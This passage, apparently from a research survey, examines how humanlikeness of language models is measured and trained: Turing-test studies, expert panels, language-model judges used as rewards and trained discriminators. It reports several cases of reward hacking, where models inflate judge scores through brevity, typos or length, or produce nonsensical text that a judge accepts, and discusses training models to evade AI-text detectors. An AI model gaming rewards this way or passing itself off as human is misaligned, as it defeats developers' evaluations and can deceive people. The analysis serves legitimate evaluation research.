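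Colloquial Finnish was an especially unreliable sign of a human. Interrogators cited it in 23 judgments, of which 2 were right, 15 wrong and 6 undecided. If people pick a machine as the human half of the time for reasons like these, it still differs from humans in ways that the average doesn't show. Interrogators who knew more about language models and gave less weight to slang might have clearly failed the machine on the same transcripts.

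Even without such cancellation, a system can pass too easily in a small study. The usual criterion is a win rate not significantly below 50%, which is easier to meet with fewer games. LLaMa without a persona met it among Prolific workers with 33 wins in 70 games, a result compatible with any true rate from about 35% to 59%. A study needs around 800 independent judgments to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 45% from 50%.

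### Better judges

There is some evidence that replacing amateur judges with better ones might improve the measure. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) played recordings of short spoken conversations to 397 people, who had to say whether one of the speakers was human. The machines were nine speech systems, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini. The listeners most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar.

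None of the nine systems passed. Listeners judged them human between 7% and 31% of the time, compared with 87% for people speaking English and 70% for people speaking Chinese. Listeners recognized the systems mostly by how they sounded. The systems scored close to humans on coherence and memory but fell short on intonation, filler words such as "um" and breathing sounds. Li and colleagues offer these shortcomings as a roadmap for developers, who could fix several of them without changing what a system says. Experienced listeners might then lose much of their advantage. That advantage may also come partly from age, since younger listeners did better too.

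In text, familiarity with AI has predicted judges' skill less reliably. Jones and Bergen found no consistent effect of how much interrogators knew about language models or how often they used chatbots. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, frequent chatbot users did better only when they faced GPT-5 and were asked to pick the machine.

People who regularly use language models for writing are much better at recognizing machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired nine native English speakers to read non-fiction articles, half written by people and half by language models given the same titles. The five who regularly used such models for writing or editing flagged 93% of the machine articles as machine-written and about 4% of the human ones, and their majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles.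 The four who rarely or never used language models for writing flagged 57% of the machine articles and 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing, but they were nearly as confident as the other five.

The experts stayed accurate when a model paraphrased its articles and when OpenAI's o1-pro was told to make its writing look human. A panel of experts is therefore a far better judge than a crowd of undergraduates, and it would be much harder for a model to get a high win rate against the panel by using slang and typos.

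Individual panel members were less robust than the panel as a whole. One expert caught at least 87% of the AI-written articles in each of the first three batches, but only 17% of those by o1-pro and none of the 30 humanized ones. This expert had relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author. Another did worse on articles by Claude, Anthropic's model, because they looked for words that ChatGPT overuses and didn't know which ones Claude overuses.

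The best possible judge would compare how probable each text is under P and under Q, and so would need to know both distributions. The experts mainly knew Q, which optimization changes. The clues they cited most often were words such as "vibrant" and "crucial", which a developer can train a model to avoid. The experts might then find new clues, as they did with o1-pro, when they noticed that human journalists keep writing "says" while the model uses synonyms. But nobody in this study trained a model against the panel, and the articles came from 2024 models, so we don't know how long the experts would have kept up.

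When a machine imitates a particular person, that person's friends have the opposite advantage as judges because they know P. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) calls its version of the test the Personal Imitation Game. The researchers built a system to impersonate the paper's lead author, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, his autobiography, a personality profile and an archive of 434,085 chat messages. The judges were 20 of his friends and colleagues, who did not know that an AI was taking part.

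In ten rounds, the judges chose between the system and a friend who was also pretending to be the author, and they picked the system seven times. In another 20 rounds, they chose between the system and the author himself, and they picked the author 13 times. Neither result differs significantly from chance (p = 0.34 and p = 0.26). Thirteen correct choices out of 20 could come from friends who can't tell the system from the author, or from friends who are right four times out of five.

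Knowing someone may help judges less than one would expect. When Wellyanto and colleagues ran the game with only humans, in groups who knew each other well, judges identified the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, which is also compatible with guessing. The rules made the task hard, because players had ten minutes to discuss a set topic, such as getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and judges could not ask about shared memories unrelated to it. Knowing the person does help in some settings. In the Individual Turing Test, another experiment that Wellyanto and colleagues describe, imitations of a volunteer did far worse with acquaintances than with strangers.

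Of the seven friends who chose the system over the author, five said they had relied on his writing style. Others found the style overdone, with too many emojis and a favorite phrase that came too early. One noticed that the impostor did not respond to an insult, whereas the real author "would've pushed back". His reaction to an insult is closer to substantive humanlikeness than his use of emojis, but a judge can only observe it by provoking him.

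### What a pass supports

If judges pick a machine as the human about half of the time over enough games, the machine can take a person's place in that kind of conversation without most such judges noticing. Jones and Bergen call this substitutability. It matters in its own right because a system that can pass for a stranger in a chat could be used for fraud or replace people whose job is to chat.

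Even if a perfect judge could only guess which player was human, the result would cover only the situations that came up in the games, and a few minutes of small talk include no decisions about invoices. The firm could instead show judges pairs of decisions on the same invoices, which would at least test the right behavior. But as the clerk example shows, a system could then gain votes by never making the clerks' less common choices. The firm would learn more by comparing how often the system and the clerks query each kind of invoice.

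Human judges are also too expensive to use for heavy optimization, which gives them some protection. Russell and colleagues paid $2 per reading, so a verdict from all five experts cost $10. A reinforcement-learning run with 300 steps and 64 outputs per step would need 19,200 verdicts, which would cost $192,000. Developers can avoid most of this cost by fitting a model to a smaller number of human verdicts and optimizing for the model's score instead. Jones and Bergen published their transcripts, and other researchers have since trained models on them. A system trained this way only has to score well on the fitted model, which may miss flaws that the human judges would notice.

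## Language models as judges and as training rewards

A developer who needs tens of thousands of ratings usually gets them from a language model. The developer writes a prompt that explains what to look for, and the model reads the text and returns a rating. Because each rating costs so little, the developer can use it directly as a training reward, and can therefore optimize a system far more heavily against a language-model judge than against a panel of people.

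### Judging alone and against a human reference

Hathidara and colleagues use three kinds of verdict in MIRRORBENCH. In the first, the judge reads only the simulated user's conversation and says whether it is realistic under a list of criteria. In the second, the judge reads the simulated and real conversations, unlabeled and in random order, and picks the one whose user sounds more human. A tie counts as half a win, so the average is a win rate. In the third, the judge rates from 0 to 1 how similar the simulated user is to the real one.

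All three measures depend heavily on which model judges. Hathidara and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user and changed only the judge. The share of "realistic" verdicts ranged from about 0.79 to 0.98, and the average similarity from about 0.45 to 0.81. The highest similarity came from GPT-4o judging its own text. The win rate was clearly above 50% when GPT-4o or GPT-5 judged, and close to or below 50% when Claude 4 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Giving judges a human reference therefore doesn't make them agree.

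The benchmark's main judge is Claude 4 Sonnet. On ordinary chatbot conversations, it gave a user played by Claude 4 Sonnet a win rate of 0.65 against real people, and one played by GPT-4o a win rate of 0.50. Its similarity ratings reversed the order, with 0.45 for Claude and 0.55 for GPT-4o. The judge may favor its own writing, or Claude may have sounded more like a typical user but less like the real user it was imitating.

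In one of the benchmark's examples, a real user wrote that Mark is faster than Mary and Mary is faster than Joe, then asked whether Joe is faster than Mark. A simulated user, given only a short topic phrase, asked whether Usain Bolt or a cheetah is faster. Either message could come from a person, so a judge needs to see the real one to notice that the simulated user asked a different question.

To put the scores on a common scale, Hathidara and colleagues add two controls. In the human-human control, the judge compares a real conversation with an exact copy of itself, and in the proxy-proxy control it does the same with a simulated one. The similarity rating should then be close to 1 and the win rate close to 0.5. If w is the simulated user's raw win rate, and HH and PP are the win rates in the two controls, then

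calibrated win rate = (w − PP) / (HH − PP)

with results below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits.

This formula doesn't work well, because HH and PP should both be 0.5. When the two texts are identical and their order is random, the expected win rate is 0.5 even if the judge always picks the first text. The controls therefore can't reveal a biased judge, and the denominator is mostly sampling noise. If HH came out at 0.51 and PP at 0.49, a raw win rate of 0.49 would become 0, while 0.51 and 0.84 would both become 1. The raw win rate doesn't need this correction, because a perfect imitator would score 0.5 without it.

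The similarity rating needs a control, which should compare different people on the same task rather than use a copy. This comparison would show what score to expect from a perfect imitator. For example, two clerks who write notes about the same invoice might get a similarity of only 0.6, and a system that imitates clerks shouldn't have to score higher.

### Sixteen traits as a reward

Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (*HAL*, 2026) broke humanlikeness down into separate traits and trained models to score well on them. They started with transcripts from Jones and Bergen's three-party Turing tests and kept the 557 games in which both conversations had at least 50 words. The human interrogators had been right in 55% of these games.

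Hasan and colleagues first asked several language models which witness was human and had them give three to five reasons. GPT-5 did best, with 65% correct. Its 2,735 reasons overlapped a lot, so the researchers grouped them by meaning into 53 clusters and had a language model merge these into 32 statements, such as "Uses lowercase texting style."

GPT-5 then read each conversation separately and rated from 1 to 5 how well each statement described the witness. A logistic regression learned a weight for each trait to predict from the ratings whether the witness was human. It was right 77.5% of the time in cross-validation, and 77.1% with only the 16 most heavily weighted traits. GPT-5's ratings evidently held more information than it had used in its own verdicts. Zhao and colleagues found a similar failure of readout in human judges.

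The 16 weights define the humanlikeness score. These are the largest in each direction:

| Trait | Weight |
|---|---|
| Brief, casual replies without over-explaining | 1.37 |
| Small typos, uneven punctuation, informal grammar | 0.71 |
| Lowercase texting style | 0.47 |
| Simple personal reasons for choices | 0.34 |
| Natural follow-up questions | −0.43 |
| Niche cultural references | −0.50 |
| Natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.73 |

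One extra point for brevity multiplies the odds of a "human" classification by about four. Brevity, typos and lowercase account for 71% of the positive weight, so a developer could raise the score by changing these surface features without changing any of the system's decisions.

Some traits that GPT-5 proposed as signs of a human have negative weights because, as Hasan and colleagues explain, the weights only reflect what separates people from machines in this dataset. Slang, for example, has a weight of −0.22, perhaps because the persona prompt in Jones and Bergen's experiments told the machines to use it. Each weight also applies with the other 15 traits held fixed, so a developer can't use it to predict what would happen if a system changed that trait.

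The score still works on systems that nobody has trained against it. Hasan and colleagues applied it to 146 doctor-patient conversations from a separate study, in which people played half of the patients and GPT-3.5-turbo played the other half. A randomly chosen human patient scored higher than a randomly chosen GPT-3.5-turbo patient about 91% of the time. The human patients averaged −1.7 and the GPT-3.5-turbo patients averaged −4.7.

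But the formula allows scores of up to 12.1. To reach that, a patient would have to write very short, misspelled, impatient messages in lowercase, with no humor, no follow-up questions and no natural phrasing. Nobody would want a model to talk like that, so the score is useful only if training stops well before the score reaches its maximum.

To create training data, Hasan and colleagues wrote 1,800 descriptions of patients and used various language models to produce seven conversations for each. GPT-5 rated the conversations on the 16 traits, which yielded 7,175 pairs with a clear difference in score. The researchers then fine-tuned seven models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better-scoring conversation in each pair more likely relative to the other. This is milder than reinforcement learning because the judge rates a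 fixed set of conversations, so the model can't keep producing new ones to find out what scores well.

The scores rose for all seven models. Hasan and colleagues examined individual traits in one of them, Qwen2.5-14B, and found that brevity changed the most. Variance collapsed on several traits, including brevity, follow-up questions and staying on topic, but grew on others, such as slang. They call these observations inconclusive. Still, one would expect this reward to cause a collapse because it scores each conversation separately, so a model gains nothing by being brief in some conversations and talkative in others, as people are.

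In the human evaluation, 69 participants played doctors and chatted with two models at a time, both playing the same patient, then said which seemed more human. With partial credit for uncertain answers, the trained Qwen model won 61.8% of its comparisons, the untrained one 53.6% and GPT-4o-mini 34.3%. The 8-point gap between the two Qwen models is based on a little over 200 comparisons for each, so chance could plausibly produce a gap about that large. The result suggests that raters find the trained model more humanlike than the other two, but it can't show how close the model is to people, because no real person played a patient.

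The raters also relied on some of the cues that the training had changed. Of 55 who explained their choices, 22 mentioned brevity, 12 casual language and 11 imperfections such as filler words and punctuation. Hasan and colleagues take this overlap as support for their traits, and it does suggest that people look for those traits. But it makes the raters a poor check on whether the gain is more than cosmetic, because they would probably have noticed shorter messages even if nothing else had changed.

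With this method, developers can see what the reward favors. Hasan and colleagues call this transparency a practical safeguard against reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without the intended improvement. It lets a developer spot the emphasis on typos before training begins, but the developer still has to check the weights and decide to change them.

### Training against a comparison with a real reply

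In Turing-RL, Wang and colleagues used a pairwise comparison as the reward. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to write a particular person's next message, either to a chatbot or in a Reddit discussion. The judge, a much larger model called Qwen3.5-397B, read the person's earlier messages, the current conversation and two possible replies, one real and one from the model being trained.

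The judge scores each reply on whether it responds to the right point, pursues a plausible goal and matches the person's style. It deducts points for copied text, for confusing the speakers, for attacking claims nobody made and for sounding like an AI assistant. The difference between the two totals becomes a rating s from 1 to 7, where 1 means that the real reply is definitely the human one, 4 means that the judge can't tell, and 7 means that the model's reply is definitely the human one. The reward is

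r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

so a tie earns 0.5, and any rating of 5 or more earns 0.67. Wang and colleagues added the cap at 5 after seeing reward hacking in their preliminary experiments. A separate penalty applies when a reply is much longer or shorter than the real one.

They compared the result with two other versions of the model. One was the starting point, which had been trained only by supervised fine-tuning on real replies. The other was trained further from that same starting point, using reinforcement learning with a similarity reward based on a judge's rating of how well the reply covered the content of the real one. In the human evaluation, 360 people saw a person's earlier messages and chose which of two replies that person had written. Each win rate below comes from 600 choices and has a margin of error of about 0.05.

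| Model | Win rate, chat | Win rate, Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Similarity reward | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Turing reward | 0.57 | 0.50 |

On Reddit, the Turing reward improved the model from clearly detectable to a tie on this measure. The similarity reward did too, and the difference between the two rewards could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61).

On chat, the model trained with the Turing reward beat both the starting model (p = 0.044) and the model trained with the similarity reward (p = 0.022). Wang and colleagues count this as a success, but by their own standard of indistinguishability, the other two models were closer to the target. The Turing-reward model scored 0.57, overshooting the target despite the cap.

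The trained model seems to have kept too closely to the conversation and to what was known about the person. A judge also rated replies on this, and on chat the trained model scored higher than the real people did. In one example, the real user changes the subject, as people talking to chatbots often do, while all the models stay with the previous answer. Changing the subject is a choice about what to say next, so a model that does it too rarely differs from people in substance as well as style.

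Wang and colleagues conclude that making replies closer in content to real ones doesn't necessarily make them more humanlike. When a language model judged the replies, the similarity reward made them closer in content to the real ones but not significantly more humanlike, whereas the Turing reward improved both. On Reddit, untrained GPT-5's long replies also covered much of what the real person had said but sounded like an assistant. However, the human ratings don't fully support this conclusion. On Reddit, the similarity reward raised the win rate with human raters from 0.41 to 0.52, so training on content did make replies harder for people to detect.

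The gains are probably more than an exploit of one judge. A different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also rated the Turing-trained model's replies highest. Wang and colleagues then tested the models trained on chat in a third setting, conversations in which users ask an assistant to carry out tasks. The average rating on the 1–7 scale was 3.27 for the starting model, 3.65 with the similarity reward and 3.86 with the Turing reward. Similarity to the real replies rose from 0.18 to 0.31 with the similarity reward and 0.32 with the Turing reward. A stylistic trick alone would be unlikely to raise similarity in content as much as a reward for similarity did.

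That is the best evidence in this literature that a humanlikeness reward can improve something it doesn't directly score, although the two judgments aren't entirely separate. The Turing judge scores replies on whether they address the right point and have a plausible goal, and replies that do either are more likely to resemble what the person actually said. In the third setting, the similarity reward achieved almost two thirds of the improvement in the humanlikeness rating without a Turing reward.

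### When the judge ignores the conversation

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe problems with several judges they used to train a companion chatbot. They first prompted leading language models to say whether a single sentence came from a person or a machine, and used the answer as the reward. The reward kept rising while the chatbot's sentences grew stranger.

They then trained two judges of their own, one that sees only the chatbot's reply and one that also sees the conversation before it. To teach the second judge to use context, they replaced the last reply in human conversations with a machine-written one and swapped users' messages between conversations so that the replies no longer fit. The table gives each judge's accuracy on ordinary test sentences and on the strange sentences from the earlier training, which Zhang and colleagues had collected as hard cases.

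| Judge | Test sentences | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 42% | 13% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 44% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 51% | 32% |
| Trained, reply only | 91% | 91% |
| Trained, with conversation | 89% | 31% |

Zhang and colleagues report that only the judge with access to the conversation was usable in reinforcement learning, although it misclassified more than two thirds of the hard cases. The judge given only the reply did better in the table, but training with it led to severe reward hacking, because the chatbot learned to sound natural and neglected logic.

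The hard cases came from a chatbot that had exploited other judges, so they mainly test whether the same tricks work on a new judge. Training a chatbot against the new judge will reward replies that exploit that judge's own mistakes. The reply-only judge sees only the reply, so it can't penalize a natural sentence that makes no sense as an answer. It is less clear why the chatbot didn't return to the old tricks when trained with the other judge, which would have accepted most of them. The final training also included a reward for empathy, which may have helped.

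Even with the usable judge, reinforcement learning produced only a small gain on an outside measure. Supervised fine-tuning raised the score on the humanlikeness part of CharacterEval, a public role-playing benchmark, from 2.85 to 3.08, and reinforcement learning raised it only to 3.12.

### How far the safeguards worked

A held-out judge, one that didn't supply the training reward, can catch a model that exploits the quirks of a single judge. In the Turing-RL experiments, the held-out judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, confirmed the direction of the gains and was at least as accurate as the human majority in most comparisons. But Wang and colleagues gave it essentially the same instructions as the training judge. If those instructions reward the wrong thing, both judges will make the same mistake. The human raters were a better check because they didn't follow the judge's scoring rules, and their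 verdicts on chat revealed the overshoot.

The score cap removes the incentive to go from a rating of 5 to a rating of 7, but it doesn't make imitation the best strategy. Suppose a perfect imitator is rated 2 half the time and 6 the other half, depending on whether its reply or the real one sounds more typical. Its average reward is 0.42. A model that always writes typical replies and is rated 5 every time earns 0.67. Lowering the cap to 4 would change these rewards to 0.33 and 0.50, so the typical replies would still earn more. All the main experiments used the cap, so they don't show how much worse the overshoot would have been without it.

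The judge seems to need the conversation for any reward that is supposed to cover more than tone, because it can't tell whether an answer is sensible without seeing the question. The evidence is Zhang and colleagues' account of their own training runs, but the reason is simple enough that it probably applies elsewhere.

A reference reply makes some ways of gaming a judge harder. In Turing-RL, the real reply sets the acceptable length, which rules out one of the easiest. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of a reference directly, though with their empathy reward and with references written by a model. Their reward model picked the better answer in 98% of test cases before the chatbot was trained on it, but it had learned to score long answers higher, and the chatbot's answers soon grew longer. When they rewarded answers for beating a reference, this growth began after about 4,000 training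 samples instead of 3,000. Replacing the continuous reward with pass or fail also delayed it.

Because safeguards can delay the problem without preventing it, the length of a training run matters. Turing-RL trained on chat for only about 100 steps, judging by the reported batch size. The simulator that Gul and colleagues trained against a frozen discriminator reached the maximum reward by step 75. The Turing reward held up better, but that doesn't show it would hold up for 1,000 steps.

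None of these safeguards would detect a loss of variety, because the judge sees only one reply or conversation at a time. If a system never pays a mismatched invoice, even a judge with full context and a real clerk's note for comparison could approve each of its decisions.

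## Trained discriminators

A trained discriminator learns from data which features to use, so it can detect differences that people miss and that no judge's prompt mentions. Its accuracy also gives a lower bound on the distance between P and Q.

### The best possible discriminator

Suppose someone flips a fair coin and shows the discriminator one output x, drawn from P for heads and from Q for tails. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a human produced x is

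D*(x) = P(x) / [P(x) + Q(x)]

The best possible discriminator answers "human" whenever this is above ½, which happens when P(x) is greater than Q(x). It is then right with probability ½ Σ max[P(x), Q(x)]. The larger of two numbers equals half their sum plus half the gap between them, and P and Q each add up to 1, so

best accuracy = ½ Σ ½ [P(x) + Q(x) + |P(x) − Q(x)|] = (1 + TV)/2

If Q equals P, D* is ½ for every output and the accuracy is 50%. If clerks query 90% of mismatched invoices and pay the rest, while a system queries all of them, TV is 0.10 and the best accuracy is 55%. A discriminator reaches 55% by labeling every payment "human" and every query "machine", which is correct for all of the system's decisions and 10% of the clerks'.

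Nobody can compute D* for open-ended text, because P is unknown. A real classifier has limited training data and may overlook some differences, so its accuracy a can't exceed the best one, and therefore

TV ≥ 2a − 1

An accuracy of 85% proves that TV is at least 0.70, but an accuracy of 50% proves nothing. The classifier may simply be bad.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, made this into a statistical test of whether P and Q differ. A researcher labels equal numbers of human and machine outputs, shuffles them, trains a classifier on some and measures its accuracy on the rest. The researcher then calculates how likely that accuracy would be by chance. If P and Q are equal, the accuracy on n test outputs has a mean of ½ and a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). With 1,000 test outputs, an accuracy above about 52.6% is significant at the 5% level.

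Small differences take a lot of data to detect. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a classifier with a true accuracy of 55% would give a significant result only about a quarter of the time with 100 test outputs, and 80% of the time with about 620. Outputs used for training can't also be used for testing, which is one reason *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) describes such tests as unsuitable for small data sets.

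### Pooling many outputs

A classifier that is right about only 55% of individual texts, which is close to chance, can identify a source much more accurately from many of its texts. If it judges each text separately and takes the majority verdict, it is right about 84% of the time with 101 texts and 98% with 401. These figures assume that the texts are independent and that the classifier is equally accurate on human and machine texts.

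The invoice discriminator violates the second assumption. It misclassifies about 90% of the clerks' decisions, so a majority vote would label nearly every clerk a machine. Multiplying the ratios P(x)/Q(x) for all the decisions works better. Since the system never pays, a single payment proves that the source is a clerk. A clerk has only about a 10% chance of paying none of 22 mismatched invoices, so after 22 decisions this method is right about 95% of the time.

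Someone who exchanges one message with a system may never notice a TV of 0.10, but it will affect a firm that uses the system on thousands of invoices. The firm should therefore ask for the discriminator's accuracy on pooled outputs as well as on single outputs.

### Frozen and fresh discriminators

A discriminator is frozen if its developer fixes it before optimizing the system, and fresh if the developer retrains it afterwards on the system's new outputs. The difference matters a lot when the discriminator's score is the training reward.

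With a frozen discriminator, the reward is the average of a fixed score over the system's outputs. The system can maximize this average by always producing the highest-scoring output, so imitating P is generally not the best strategy, even if the discriminator was perfect when the developer froze it. Suppose the system starts out querying 99% of mismatched invoices and paying 1%, while clerks pay 10%. Then D* is 0.48 for a query and 0.91 for a payment, because the system pays too rarely. The system will learn to pay every mismatched invoice if it is trained hard on this reward. Its average score rises from 0.48 to 0.91, and its TV from the clerks rises from 0.09 to 0.90.

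A fresh discriminator trained at this point would score payments 0.09 and queries 1, and would be right 95% of the time. Using it as the reward would push the system back toward querying. The system might overshoot again, so developers retrain the discriminator often. The reward stops favoring some outputs over others only when the best discriminator scores every output ½, which requires Q to equal P.

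A text generator can pass a frozen discriminator by changing the cues it relies on, such as a lack of typos. To pass a freshly trained one, the generator must leave no cue that the classifier can find. Off-the-shelf detectors of AI-written text are frozen, and they generally become less accurate when developers train generators against them.

Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, alternate between training a generator and training a discriminator. If the discriminator were always optimal, the generator would be minimizing the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the average of the KL divergences of P and Q from their midpoint. This divergence is zero only when Q equals P. But Arora, Ge and colleagues point out in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) that this result requires a discriminator of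 unlimited capacity and unlimited data.

A discriminator used in training is also a poor choice for the final evaluation, even if the developer kept retraining it. Lopez-Paz and Oquab recommend training a new one on held-out data, because the old one may have overfitted to particular generator artifacts.

### A computational Turing test

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, asked nine open-weight models to imitate particular users of X, Bluesky and Reddit by writing one-sentence replies to real messages. Eight of the models had roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the ninth was Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. To evaluate the imitations, the researchers trained a new classifier, based on the older language model BERT, to separate the machine replies from human ones.

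With a persona prompt, which described the user's interests and style, the classifier's accuracy was at least 85% for every model on every platform. Pagan and colleagues then tried to bring it down by adding one aid at a time:

| Change | Effect on the classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adding the persona description | Almost none, or a slight increase |
| Adding 10 of the user's earlier replies as style examples | Down about 2–6 points |
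| Adding relevant earlier posts by the user | Down a further 2–10 points |
| Fine-tuning on users' replies | Mixed, with large increases for some models |

Finally, they had each model write 20 candidate replies, scored them with a separate classifier based on features such as word length and punctuation, and kept the one rated most likely to pass as human. This usually lowered the BERT classifier's accuracy by another 5 to 10 points. The BERT classifier was still right 70–80% of the time, which implies a TV of at least 0.40 to 0.60.

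The features that best identified machine replies changed as the replies improved. On X, hashtag and emoji counts were among the most useful at first, but average word length became the most useful after the prompts improved. A classifier trained only at the start would have kept relying on hashtags and emojis, and so would have overstated the progress.

Pagan and colleagues also measured how close each reply was in meaning to the real user's, using the cosine similarity between their embeddings. The table gives the median similarity for the persona prompt and for the two ways of choosing among 20 candidates.

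| Platform | Persona prompt | Chosen to pass as human | Chosen for similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| X | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Reddit | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

The replies that were hardest to detect were less similar in meaning to the real replies than the persona prompt's replies were. Selecting replies for their similarity in meaning to the real reply, which is possible only when the real reply is already known, didn't consistently make them harder to detect. Pagan and colleagues conclude that sounding human and preserving meaning are competing goals.

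The evidence that the two goals conflict is weaker than that. The two ways of choosing picked the same candidate 5–10% of the time, and chance would give 5%. Strongly opposed goals should have produced an overlap below 5%, so these look closer to unrelated. It's also unclear how similar the replies should be to the real ones. A user who answered the same message twice might write two very different replies, and a bland, on-topic reply could be closer to the first than the second is. Better imitation may therefore account for some of the drop in similarity.

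Still, a classifier that sees only the reply can't reward relevance, as Zhang and colleagues found with their reply-only judge.

### A user simulator trained against a moving discriminator

Gul and colleagues trained UserLM-2.0, their simulator of chatbot users, with reinforcement learning, which applies much more optimization pressure than choosing the best of 20 candidates. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they had fine-tuned on real users' messages to chatbots. The simulator received a naturalness reward of 1 if a discriminator gave its conversation more than a 50% chance of being real, and 0 otherwise. Other rewards encouraged it to convey its assigned task and to end the conversation at the right time.

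Gul and colleagues retrained the discriminator every 25 steps. Half of its training data came from the latest 25 steps and half from earlier in the run, so that the simulator couldn't fool it again with methods that had worked earlier.

They evaluated the result with three detectors: a new discriminator trained separately for each simulator, a shared discriminator trained on all the simulators together, and Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. The first three columns of numbers show how human each detector rated the conversations on average, and the last shows how many conversations fooled at least one detector.

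| Source of the conversations | New discriminator | Shared discriminator | Pangram | Fooled at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator before RL | 25.3% | 50.7% | 50.7% | 68.2% |
| RL without a naturalness reward | 6.6% | 21.0% | 34.4% | 42.0% |
| RL with a frozen discriminator | 0.8% | 3.2% | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| RL with a retrained discriminator | 9.4% | 36.1% | 59.2% | 71.8% |
| Real users | 96.4% | 84.3% | 85.1% | 100% |

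Retraining the discriminator made a large difference on every measure. It also did better on all three detectors than leaving out the naturalness reward. Gul and colleagues also tried using language-model judges as the source of the reward, but the two resulting simulators fooled at least one detector only 14.0% and 24.5% of the time.

But the comparison with the simulator before RL is much less favorable. Only Pangram rated the conversations as more human after training. The shared discriminator's average fell from 50.7% to 36.1%, and the new discriminator's fell from 25.3% to 9.4%. These declines aren't visible in the last column because a conversation has to fool only one of the three. The most likely explanation is that learning to stay on task made the simulator less natural, and the retrained discriminator prevented part of the damage.

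The averages also give a rough lower limit on TV, because TV is at least the gap between a discriminator's average scores for human and machine outputs. Real users averaged 96.4% across all the new discriminators. If that figure holds for UserLM-2.0's own discriminator, the TV between UserLM-2.0's conversations and real ones is at least 0.87, compared with at least 0.71 before RL.

In another training run, Gul and colleagues removed the rewards for conveying the task and for ending on time. Pangram's average rose to 78.8%, but the new discriminator's was only 2.7%. Someone who checked only with Pangram would have picked this simulator as the most natural.

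The discriminators from the training run show the same pattern. As the simulator learned to fool each retrained discriminator, it continued to fool the older ones, but each new discriminator could detect the simulator's earlier conversations. The run lasted 156 steps, enough for about six retrainings, and the simulator's conversations still contained many detectable cues at the end. Nobody knows whether a longer run would have removed them.

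Some measures of behavior moved closer to people's. The share of the simulator's messages that contributed nothing to its task fell from 18.6% before RL to 4.3% after, compared with 6.9% for real users. After RL, about a third of its messages only repeated earlier requests, which is almost exactly the share for real users, but the two shares were already close before RL. The simulator remained wordy, using 59 words for each goal it conveyed, while real users used 34. Gul and colleagues had no human raters, so we don't know whether people would find the trained simulator more natural.

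### What a fresh discriminator can miss

Showing a discriminator all the available data can make it less useful. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested GANs that produced pictures of bedrooms and faces. Classifiers that worked on the raw pixels identified the generated pictures almost perfectly, however good the pictures looked, because they all contained faint checkerboard patterns. To compare the generators usefully, the researchers had to convert the pictures into features with a network trained on natural photographs. Gul and colleagues similarly hid the assistant's messages from their discriminator because differences between assistants' styles always revealed which conversations were simulated.

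An accuracy near 100% therefore shows that P and Q differ, but the difference may be trivial. The firm could avoid this by giving its discriminator only the invoice and the decision, not the note. But the discriminator then can't detect differences in information it isn't given, a limitation it shares with scores that use fixed embeddings.

A discriminator's size also limits what it can detect. Arora and colleagues proved that a discriminator with p adjustable parameters can't reliably tell P from a long enough list of samples from P. If the list has about p/ε² samples, times a constant and a logarithmic factor, the discriminator's average scores for the two differ by at most ε. For any single discriminator, the average over a long list is close to the average over P. The number of meaningfully different discriminators with p parameters is limited, so a long enough list makes the averages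 close for all of them at once. Giving the discriminator more human samples doesn't help, because the limit comes from its capacity.

A logistic regression on 12 features, like the one Zhao and colleagues trained, has 13 parameters. With ε at 0.1, p/ε² is 1,300. A system that only repeats a few thousand human answers could therefore limit such a classifier's accuracy to around 55%. For Gul and colleagues' discriminator, which has 395 million parameters, the same formula gives about 40 billion texts. A list that long isn't a practical concern, but the theorem doesn't rule out that a much shorter one would also work.

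This result applies to discriminators that see one output at a time. A program that compares a system's outputs with each other can easily detect the trick by looking for repeats. If the system chooses at random from 2,000 stored answers, there is a 50% chance of a repeat within about 53 outputs.

In *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) proposed another way to detect a lack of variety. They noticed that the best discriminator needs only two numbers for each text, the probability P(x) that a human would write it and the probability Q(x) that the model would. Q(x) comes directly from the model. To estimate P(x), they asked 20 crowd workers to rate from 1 to 5 how typical each sentence was. On a set of Reddit comments, the average rating had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of the sentence's actual frequency.

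The HUSE score comes from a simple classifier that uses only the rating and the model's log-probability per word. The classifier labels each sentence according to the 16 most similar ones, and HUSE is twice its error rate. A score of 1 means the classifier can only guess, and a score of 0 means it is always right. With perfect estimates of P and Q, HUSE would equal 1 − TV.

Hashimoto and colleagues then lowered the models' temperature setting, which makes likely words even more likely, and compared HUSE with a version that used only the human ratings.

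| Task | Temperature | Ratings only | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| News headlines | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| Chat replies | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Chat replies | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.49 |

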